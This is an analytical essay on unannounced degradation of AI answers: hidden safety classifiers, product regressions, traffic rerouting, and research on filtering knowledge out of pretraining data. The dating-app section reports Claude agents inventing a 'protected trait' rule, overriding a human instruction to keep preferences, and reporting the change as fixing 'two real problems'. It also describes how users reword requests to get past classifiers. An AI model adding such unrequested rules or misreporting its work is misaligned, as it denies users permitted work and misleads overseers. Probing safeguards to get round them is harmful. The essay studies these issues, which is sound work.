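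Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that. Gizmodo writes that Anthropic was changing prompts to produce faulty results, and quotes a Reddit user who compared it to "poisoning your code base". The passage from the card mentions only limited effectiveness, which could mean a vague answer or an incorrect one. An incorrect answer would do much more damage, because a programmer might build on it.

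### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

In the explanation Willison reproduces, Anthropic says that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and said that, beginning that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

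The reasoning is that a notice helps someone trying to get past the classifier. They can reword a blocked request until the notice stops appearing, and they know at once which wording worked. To resist this, the classifier has to catch the rewordings too, along with harmless questions that resemble them. Without a notice, the person has to judge the quality of each answer to find out whether they got through. This is slow, so the classifier can be narrower and catch fewer harmless questions.

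This seems right, and it fits what a spokesperson told Goldman, that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. But hiding a safeguard only slows probing. A customer could compare Fable's answers with another model's, or run the code to see how it performed, and rival AI developers are unusually well equipped to do both. The claim of "very few false positives" is also hard to verify, since an engineer whose harmless question got a weakened answer would have had no reason to report it.

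The switch to a visible fallback makes complaint counts harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden safeguard wrongly weakened the answers to 5 requests in every 100,000 and the visible one wrongly diverts 50. Complaints would rise from zero, partly because the safeguard catches ten times as many harmless requests and partly because people can now see it. Each affected person would probably lose less, because they would know to ask another model. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

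### Claude Code in the spring

A few months earlier, users of Claude Code had complained about worse answers without a system card prompting them. Anthropic's April 23 review traced their reports to three changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In effect | What it did | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Model thought less before answering | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
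| Bug in clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | After an idle hour, earlier reasoning disappeared on every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Limited final answers to 100 words, with exceptions for detailed tasks | Worse code |

Anthropic says it explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product and later added notices at startup, though most people left the setting at medium. Some of the users who complained had probably clicked past the explanation. The review mentions no such notice for the other two changes.

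The users were right that quality had fallen, and often about how. Tessl's *Anthropic postmortem shows how small changes compounded into Claude Code failure* (2026) quotes one who noticed a major decline within about a week and had changed nothing at their end. Others reported that their usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic believes this was a side effect of the reasoning bug, which kept the service from reusing stored work on earlier parts of a conversation.

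Stella Laurenzo went further and audited 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command). According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had gone from researching code before editing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's review didn't verify everything in her audit, but the symptoms matched closely. Most people who sense a decline have no such record of what the tool did before.

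Users have done less well at guessing causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes a similar wave of complaints that year, when some users suspected deliberate throttling and others a quantized model, whose parameters are stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Skeptics blamed the complainers' long conversations and growing codebases. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company instead found that it had sent some requests to the wrong servers, that some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and that the system had picked lower-quality responses too often.

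Throttling would have been a better guess in spring 2026. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence, which the company accepted in return for faster responses and usage limits that lasted longer. Its statement that "We never intentionally degrade our models" is defensible, since it had changed a product setting rather than the model, but the effect on users is much the same.

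Finding the real causes required data that only the company had. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated internal changes hid it from the staff investigating, so they took more than a week to find it. InfoQ adds that many staff were using different builds from the public one. To find the harmful instruction, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

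No single user could have measured the 3% drop. If 3% means a fall from 73% to 70% of tasks completed, detecting it reliably would take about 3,500 tasks with the instruction and another 3,500 without it, and the instruction was live for only four days. It was also released on the same day as Opus 4.7, so any drop users noticed could have come from the new model instead.

Even Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. People often say that a model has got worse. In 2023 they accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI denied major changes and that many observers attributed the complaints to the novelty wearing off. A wave of such complaints is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that a model has got worse.

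### The model name in the log

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). A week later, a user on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, asked whether the model was "being silently routed to GPT-5.2" (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user wrote that they had been working with the model since the morning when, in the afternoon, it suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written the response.

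The switch was deliberate policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability, and that classifiers sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work. At the time of writing, only the latest test version of the command-line tool notified users of the switch, and OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. The company had announced the general policy, and users could find the name of the responding model in the API logs, but many would have received no message.

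OpenAI expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say on that page how many users it would affect. At the time, OpenAI applied its checks largely to whole accounts, so a programmer it had flagged could lose the better model for all their work, even work unrelated to security. The Hacker News user later reported being back on GPT-5.2 even after verifying their identity through OpenAI's access program.

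This is the clearest case here of someone detecting a deliberate switch from its effects. The user had a comparison from the same day, and slowness is easier to notice than a slight fall in quality. The log then confirmed the user's suspicion. A log would have helped less with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because the model kept answering under its own name.

Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April, Codex notified users of the switch, and a separate banner warned those with several flags that responses might take longer. He collects reports of false positives from GitHub, including one from someone doing routine interface work and another from an entrant in a machine-learning competition. Because users no longer had to notice a difference themselves before they could complain, the notices could explain a rise in reports between February and April, even if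 the classifier had become more accurate.

### The dating app and the sabotage claims

In late November 2026, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* covers the most prominent accusation, from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking app Keeper. He had Google's Gemini 4 Neon audit the company's code. He said the audit found that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and deliberately sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

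Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He said some of the reports resembled what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task.

The evidence for the skin-tone rule is fairly good. Kozloski published a code change that lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author and makes skin tone a protected field. He also published a test case in which a member who had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important lost both preferences. He had not released logs to support the claim about the IQ model.

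Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives Keeper's own timeline, which was assembled by an engineer from work logs and summarized by Neon. On October 20, the machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. Within two hours, one of Claude's helper agents had labeled ethnicity a "protected trait" and another had added skin tone. Two days later, a review agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems." In November, a different agent adopted the rule while working on a new task.

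If the timeline is accurate, it fits Arbus's explanation much better than a hidden safeguard. The rule began with one agent's label and spread as other agents treated it as settled. The June safeguard was aimed at frontier model development, which has little to do with dating preferences. In November, Anthropic disclosed new limits on abilities that could directly speed up building AI systems, but those apply to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to iXBT, Arbus said that Opus 5.5, the model on Keeper's code change, doesn't have the latest training changes.

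"Overcaution" understates what Keeper describes. Its agents overrode a human instruction and then gave the humans a misleading report, so the effect was close to an unannounced refusal. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the code also silently discarded another trait, such as blue eyes, apparently by accident.

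The IQ claim is weaker, partly because Kozloski framed the audit by telling Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which invites a yes. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* cites Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, on the related problem that models under pressure readily confess to errors even when their decisions were sound. A simple control would be to give Neon the same instruction with code written by people or by Neon itself, and count how often it reports sabotage.

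An artist known as Astropulse posted that an image model built with Claude's help was still producing broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, though "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side". The two systems wrote different programs, so one bad design decision could explain the gap. To separate sabotage from error, someone would have to give Claude many tasks of similar difficulty, half of them for training AI models, and compare how often the code had serious faults in each half.

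Claude's ordinary failures were common enough to produce many examples that looked suspicious. iXBT, citing the Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research problems. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A developer whose experiment was abandoned can easily attribute the failure to a motive that other people have already suggested.

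Anthropic had helped to make that motive believable. The company had chosen to hide the June safeguard, which Arbus called a mistake in November, although Clubic describes the episode as a technical problem that was fixed in two days. After that, a machine-learning engineer can reasonably wonder whether a bad answer is deliberate. The hidden safeguard made complaints less reliable because it could weaken answers in June without producing any complaints, and because it encouraged people in November to blame it for unrelated faults.

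Arbus's denial also doesn't settle the matter for users of Fable 5.2. Anthropic says its new training limits should not affect ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. If the limits affect more than intended, users would get weaker answers with no notice. Checking this would require a matched comparison, which Astropulse's two image models don't provide.

### When an unannounced loss becomes a complaint

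Laurenzo and the Codex user both used their tools heavily, knew how those tools had performed before, and had records to check. Most unannounced losses probably become public only when users have similar experience and can check the results.

People can notice an obvious fault even when it is rare. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team, describes a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions, but anyone who got Korean halfway through an English explanation could see that something had gone wrong. At Keeper, the engineers had asked for the opposite of what Claude did and could read the code whenever they liked, but the rule stayed in place for about five weeks, until posts about sabotage led Kozloski to order an audit.

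Programmers can notice worsening answers much more easily than most professionals, because they may use the same tool all day and can run the code. A physician who asks once about an unusual drug interaction has no earlier answer for comparison and may never learn whether the advice was right. A virologist whose experiment fails can think of many explanations before suspecting the model. The absence of complaints from medicine and biology about quietly worsening answers is therefore weak evidence that the answers haven't worsened. When many programmers complain of a decline, it is often real, but their theories about its cause are much less reliable.

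Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data would also leave users with no better past version of the model to remember. Claude Code's users complained in March partly because they remembered how it had worked in February. Users of a filtered model could still compare it with its predecessor or a competitor's model, but either comparison would be harder if the new model was better at most other things, and harder still if it confabulated answers about the missing subject.

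## What models do when the knowledge has been filtered out

People who get a bad answer from a commercial model usually have to guess the cause. In three experiments, researchers removed the knowledge and trained matching models on unfiltered text, so they knew that filtering caused the differences between the models. Few ordinary people have used these models, unlike OpenAI's gpt-oss, which OpenAI also trained on filtered data.

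### What the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms as keywords. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two. The keywords include "bioinformatics", "immunosuppressive therapies" and the name of an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA, so the filter was bound to catch much ordinary medicine and biology. On a mixed set of test documents, it caught 98% of the weapons-related ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were weapons-related.

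The amount of harmless text lost depends heavily on the second-stage classifier. The researchers set its cutoff very low, so it removed almost anything doubtful. With a much higher cutoff, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main corpus, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone. They released a model trained on this lightly filtered text but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge the model kept.

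The researchers measured what the other models had lost with WMDP-Bio, a public four-option test on biology that is harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test, so they dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

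In the table, the strict filter is the keyword list alone. The weaker filter adds the classifier in the final stage of training.

| Test | Chance | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 25% | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 25% | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
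| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0% | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 25% | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

The unfiltered model scored about 43% on the first test, as would a model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest. The strictly filtered model scored as if it knew 14%. Even that 14% is probably mostly skill at multiple choice, because the same model fell to chance once the options were hidden. The filter seems to have removed nearly all the knowledge the test could detect, but the unfiltered model apparently lacked three-quarters of the answers to begin with. A frontier model that knows most of them could lose far more.

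Unrelated abilities barely changed. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, because the paper elsewhere reports a different score on that test, 51.87%, for the unfiltered model. To check whether the filtered model was just unused to multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained both models on almost 100,000 documents in that format. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them didn't change.

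Filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt, but the test that showed this was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to make them trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract. The models' success is therefore weak evidence that they could do research with supplied facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. Whether that would satisfy a virologist depends on how well the models use it on harder tasks.

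### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford removed a much larger subject, medicine. They counted diagnosis, drugs, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry or public health. When they classified whole documents, 18% came out as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document would remove the non-medical half too, and would still miss medical passages elsewhere, since only about 23% of all documents contained none. Filtering by token avoids much of this, and it damaged a model's grasp of biology less than document filtering did for the same damage to its grasp of medical text.

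Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had more effect on how well the larger ones predicted medical text. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder predicted that text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth. The one seven-thousandth figure is probably an extrapolation, because the smallest model would have used only about 900 times less computing power than the largest. The trend may also not hold for very capable models, which Rathi and Radford note might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

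On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering also slightly reduced their performance in biology, the most closely related field, but had no noticeable effect in other sciences or the humanities.

An experiment at Anthropic found a similar pattern. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model beat chance by 8.7 points and filtering removed 2.9 of them. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter achieved a 42% reduction with the answer options shown and slightly over 100% with them hidden.

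The Anthropic figure is small in absolute terms. If the models guessed whenever they lacked the answer, the unfiltered one had the knowledge to answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. Filtering would then have removed the knowledge needed for about four questions in every hundred, and both models would have been guessing on 88 others. Most of the filtered model's wrong answers would have been wrong without filtering too.

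Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss on harmless tests at the filtering setting they chose, but more aggressive filtering lowered scores, mainly in chemistry and biology. They also found that a classifier's test score doesn't guarantee that it will filter well. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents did so badly as a second stage that the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. A developer would have to train a model on the filtered text to find out how much the filter had reduced the model's useful abilities.

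### What the filtered models wrote

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. report only multiple-choice scores and measures of how well the models predict text. Neither paper includes any free-form answers, and O'Brien et al. didn't train their models to hold a conversation. Multiple-choice tests also don't offer "I don't know" as an option, so these results can't show whether a user would get an admission of ignorance or a confident wrong answer.

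Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering reduced the share of correct answers tenfold according to one passage in the paper, and up to twentyfold according to another. The judge counted an answer as correct if its statements were true, even if they didn't address the question, so the share of useful answers may have been lower.

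The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. One is how adults usually get botulism, which is poisoning by a bacterial toxin. The unfiltered model said the cause was contaminated food and named the right bacterium. The model that was given medical tokens in training but not trained to predict them answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. The one trained with placeholders described botulism as the formation of a new cell, then repeated "cell division" until the text broke down. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature, and the document-filtered one gave a temperature cutoff for each in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

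Three filtered models each answered the same five questions. None of the 15 answers is a refusal or an admission of ignorance. Most are wrong, off the subject or repetitive, though two from the document-filtered model are roughly right. Fifteen answers are too few to rule out occasional admissions of ignorance. If 18% of all answers contained one, a sample of 15 would still include none about 5% of the time. The effective sample is smaller than 15 because the models answered the same questions.

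The document-filtered model's answers would probably mislead the most people. It called diabetic retinopathy a rare genetic condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. The condition is damage to the retina and a common complication of diabetes, but the false definition is fluent and sounds medical. By contrast, hardly anyone would believe that social media causes botulism. Partial removal may therefore be harder to notice than thorough removal, at least in models this small. A much larger model would write better prose about a subject it had never learned, so even thorough removal might produce believable errors.

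### What unlearned models write

The evidence on unlearning is more limited. Rathi and Radford also tested RMU, a method that trains a model to turn its internal activity on unwanted text toward a random pattern. They print none of the resulting model's answers, but they report its error in predicting medical text, which was about three times that of the model trained with placeholders and apparently stood at 10.73. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give an error of about 11.5. A model that close to random guessing would probably write nonsense about medicine, which a user would notice at once.

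For circuit breaking, O'Brien and colleagues again report only scores. They found that its effect wears off quickly when the model is trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A hospital that adapted an unlearned open-weight model to its own documents might therefore restore the missing knowledge unintentionally. A hospital that used the same model as released would get the bad answers, and the two could disagree in good faith about whether the model had the knowledge.

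### Why a gap produces an answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confabulation by the two main stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. If that text gives many people's birthdays but not one particular person's, the model learns that a date follows "was born on" but has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. So it writes a date that is almost certainly wrong.

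The paper makes this precise by comparing two tasks. One is writing a true statement. The other is judging whether a given statement is true, when half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The researchers prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For the missing birthday, the model can't judge better than a coin toss, so its error rate in judging is about one-half. V is 2, counting the right date and "I don't know", and E is 364. Pretraining keeps δ small. The error rate in writing is therefore close to 1 − 2/364, or more than 99%.

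A model could avoid the error by always writing "I don't know", but it would then match its training text poorly and δ would be large, because text that mentions someone's birthday nearly always gives the date.

The paper also estimates how often a freshly pretrained model will make errors of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because many facts appearing only once implies that the sample missed many others. This estimate doesn't apply to filtered text, because filtered text is no longer a random sample. A filter could delete every fact about a toxin, including those that appeared once, which would lower the estimate even though the model would have learned less about the toxin.

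The proof also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that the training text contains. A filter breaks that assumption, because it removes the questions along with the answers. Kalai and colleagues treat unfamiliar questions as a further source of error. Their theory suggests that a filtered model is likely to confabulate, but the answers Rathi and Radford printed are more direct evidence.

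Kalai and colleagues argue that training after pretraining, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead, because developers want good scores on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct.

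Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, that instruction when they asked for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### What makes a model admit ignorance

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so a blind guess among four options loses half a point on average and "I don't know" is the better response.

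If this account is right, changing the reward should change the behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this directly by using reinforcement learning to reward models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that incentives matter, although the models tested hadn't had a subject filtered out.

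Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internal workings of ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as they processed unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that left out the necessary facts. Before each model wrote anything, the researchers measured how strongly it favored words that begin an answer over words that begin an admission of not knowing. On average, the models favored answering 27% of the questions, with a range from 11% to 41%.

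The models partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the lean toward answering was stronger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced wrong decisions about whether to answer to a small set of components. Those in the earlier layers increase the lean toward answering, which those in the later layers often reduce too little. A small added program that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The researchers conclude that the models already contain a useful signal but fail to act on it. That fits the idea that training rewards guessing, but the study didn't test this idea because it didn't change how the models were trained.

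These models leaned toward an admission on 73% of the unanswerable questions, while Rathi and Radford's printed answers contain no admissions. One reason may be that commercial developers give their models much more training in conversation. The questions also differ. Questions about the distant future look unanswerable, whereas a filtered model might not recognize that it should decline an ordinary-looking question about treating a blood clot.

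There is some evidence that a filtered model can still recognize questions about the removed subject and refuse them. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier reading a filtered model's internal activity could tell medical from nonmedical text almost as well as with an unfiltered model. They also trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered text refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered other requests normally. The researchers suspect that it had learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't.

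That success depended on the method of filtering. The model that processed medical tokens in training without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing medical fields, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer who had filtered out both fields would find it hard to train the model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer "I don't know" to questions about neurology.

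Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can also reduce unsupported answers. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that this instruction eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave unsupported answers to 6% of questions.

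### Illustration 1: from a refusal back to its cause

Suppose that users run into 1,000 failures, of which missing knowledge caused 100 and withholding caused 900. Before anyone looks at what the users saw, the chance that removal caused a given failure is 10%. Suppose also that a failure caused by withholding is ten times as likely to lead to a public complaint about a refusal, with rates of 10% and 1%. Withholding then produces 90 such complaints and removal produces one. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same result:

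P(removal | refusal complaint) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 1/91, or about 1.1%

These numbers are invented, but only the prior and the ratio of ten affect the result. If developers routinely trained filtered models to refuse, the ratio might fall to two, and the probability would be about 5%.

The calculation is about what caused one failure, and one model can have both kinds of protection. If a classifier stops a request before the model reads it, the refusal isn't evidence about whether the model lacks the knowledge. The refusal is equally likely whether or not the developer filtered the training data, so a 10% prior that the knowledge is missing stays at 10%. A virologist who gets the block lifted might discover only then that the model doesn't know the subject.

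A complaint about a confident wrong answer is better evidence that knowledge was filtered out than a complaint about a refusal. But ordinary mistakes and deliberate silent degradation can produce the same kind of answer, so identifying the cause would still require comparing the model with a matched, unfiltered one.

### Illustration 2: 100 refusals and 100 wrong answers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user who gets a refusal takes ten minutes to find the answer elsewhere. A user who notices a wrong answer spends ten minutes finding the mistake and another ten replacing it. Users notice 60 of 100 wrong answers. Nobody acts on 30 of the 40 they miss, but each of the other ten wastes an eight-hour day. Of the people who know that something went wrong, 1% complain in public.

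| | 100 refusals | 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 100 × 10 minutes = 17 hours | 60 × 20 minutes = 20 hours |
| Unnoticed, no consequences | None | 30 × 0 = 0 hours |
| Unnoticed, acted on | None | 10 × 8 hours = 80 hours |
| Total cost | 17 hours | 100 hours |
| Expected complaints | 1 | 0.6 |

The wrong answers cause about six times the losses but 40% fewer complaints. Most of the losses fall on ten people who don't know they have anything to complain about. Even if they later discover their work was wasted, they may not trace the waste to the model.

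The result depends mainly on how often people act on errors they missed. If nobody did, the two columns would be nearly equal. Hours are the wrong unit in medicine, because one missed error could injure a patient.

The comparison is also unfair to removal because it assumes that the filtered model gets all 100 questions wrong. It will get some right, as the document-filtered model roughly did when Rathi and Radford asked it how to treat an arterial blood clot. A classifier that blocks the whole subject withholds the right answers too. If the filtered model answered half of the questions correctly and the other 50 went wrong in the same proportions, the time lost would fall to 50 hours, still three times that lost to refusals. Training the model to decline all 100 would reduce the time lost to 17 hours, but users would lose the 50 correct answers.

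## Complaints about gpt-oss, a released model with filtered training data

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Within days, people complained that the models refused too much, knew too little and made things up. OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology out of their training data, so these complaints could in principle be about knowledge that OpenAI removed on purpose.

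### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI writes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), those filters consisted of OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags harmful text, and other safety classifiers. OpenAI described filtering as an additional layer of defense and relied mainly on measures after pretraining. Neither document gives the share of text removed or how much of it was harmless biology, whereas O'Brien and colleagues published figures on both for their filter.

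OpenAI also reduced several other biology-related datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of how attackers might misuse gpt-oss. Halving a dataset removes much less knowledge than filtering out a subject. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in only one document had an even chance of disappearing, but a fact that appeared in ten had a chance of about one in a thousand. If OpenAI instead showed the model each document half as often, no facts disappeared from the training data.

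### Refusals

The blogger Zvi collected reactions to the launch in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. One tester, Sherveen Mashayekhi, couldn't get the model to confirm that he was typing the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise." In the Hugging Face thread *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, Theodophilus complained that the larger model cited vague length limits instead of writing long answers, and that it rejected requests as too resource-intensive even though it was running on the user's own hardware. A reply in another thread, *gpt-oss is actually good. even on less common benchmark*, mentions "ubiquitous and absurd refusals."

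VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* reports that gpt-oss-120b complied less than 40% of the time on SpeechMap, near the bottom of comparable open models. SpeechMap tests whether models will comply with requests for disallowed, biased or politically sensitive text, and OpenAI presumably intended some of these refusals.

Refusal training explains these complaints well. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read that reasoning. In emschwartz's Hacker News thread *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, a commenter wrote that the model quoted the policy "quite religiously" in every refusal they had looked at.

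OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, so the outdated length policies that Theodophilus believed OpenAI had left in the model may not exist. Even an invented policy would point to refusal training, because a lack of knowledge about a subject wouldn't explain why the model cited a rule about length.

Wallace and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the refusals were separate from the model's knowledge. They rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which could bring its refusals close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one biology test with written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused. A copy with the compliance training, extra biology training and a web browser scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The released model's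 zero clearly didn't measure what it knew, though it may not have had all of the ability that the copy showed.

The biology filter is a poor explanation for these refusals, because neither song lyrics nor long answers have anything to do with weapons.

OpenAI's safety results give the share of responses that weren't unsafe. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the results don't show how often the models wrongly refuse. Zvi thought OpenAI had accepted more annoying defaults because users can attack an open model in more ways.

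### Thin general knowledge

In a Hugging Face thread titled *This model is unbelievably ignorant*, the user phil111 asked gpt-oss-20b to list the six main characters of the sitcom *Two and a Half Men* and the actors who played them. The model got Charlie Sheen and Jon Cryer right, named the wrong actor for the third character and invented the other three. Another user in the thread said the model couldn't recite the Jedi and Sith codes from *Star Wars*. VentureBeat quotes a researcher known as kalomaze, who wrote that even gpt-oss-120b had less knowledge of the world than a good model with 32 billion parameters.

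OpenAI's own tests support the general complaint. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA has questions on public facts about people. The models had no web access in either test. The model card compares gpt-oss only with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. In the table, "no answer" is the share left after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
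|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong (hallucination rate) | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| SimpleQA | No answer | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA | Right | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA | Wrong (hallucination rate) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| PersonQA | No answer | 21.1% | 31.3% | 28.3% |

OpenAI says it expected these results because smaller models have less world knowledge and hallucinate more often. That probably explains much of the difference between the two gpt-oss models, but not why gpt-oss-20b does worse than other models of its size. According to phil111, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B score between 10% and 12% on SimpleQA. He calls the gap "an order of magnitude," but by those numbers it is less than twofold. His larger claim depends on his belief that nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's right answers were about science and academic subjects,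 but he gives no count.

The comparison by size is also a little unfair, because gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, which may limit how much it can recall. But phil111 says a Qwen3 model with a similar design did far better on his private general-knowledge quiz. He gives a score of 57.1 out of 100 for that model but none for gpt-oss-20b. If he is right, size is only part of the explanation.

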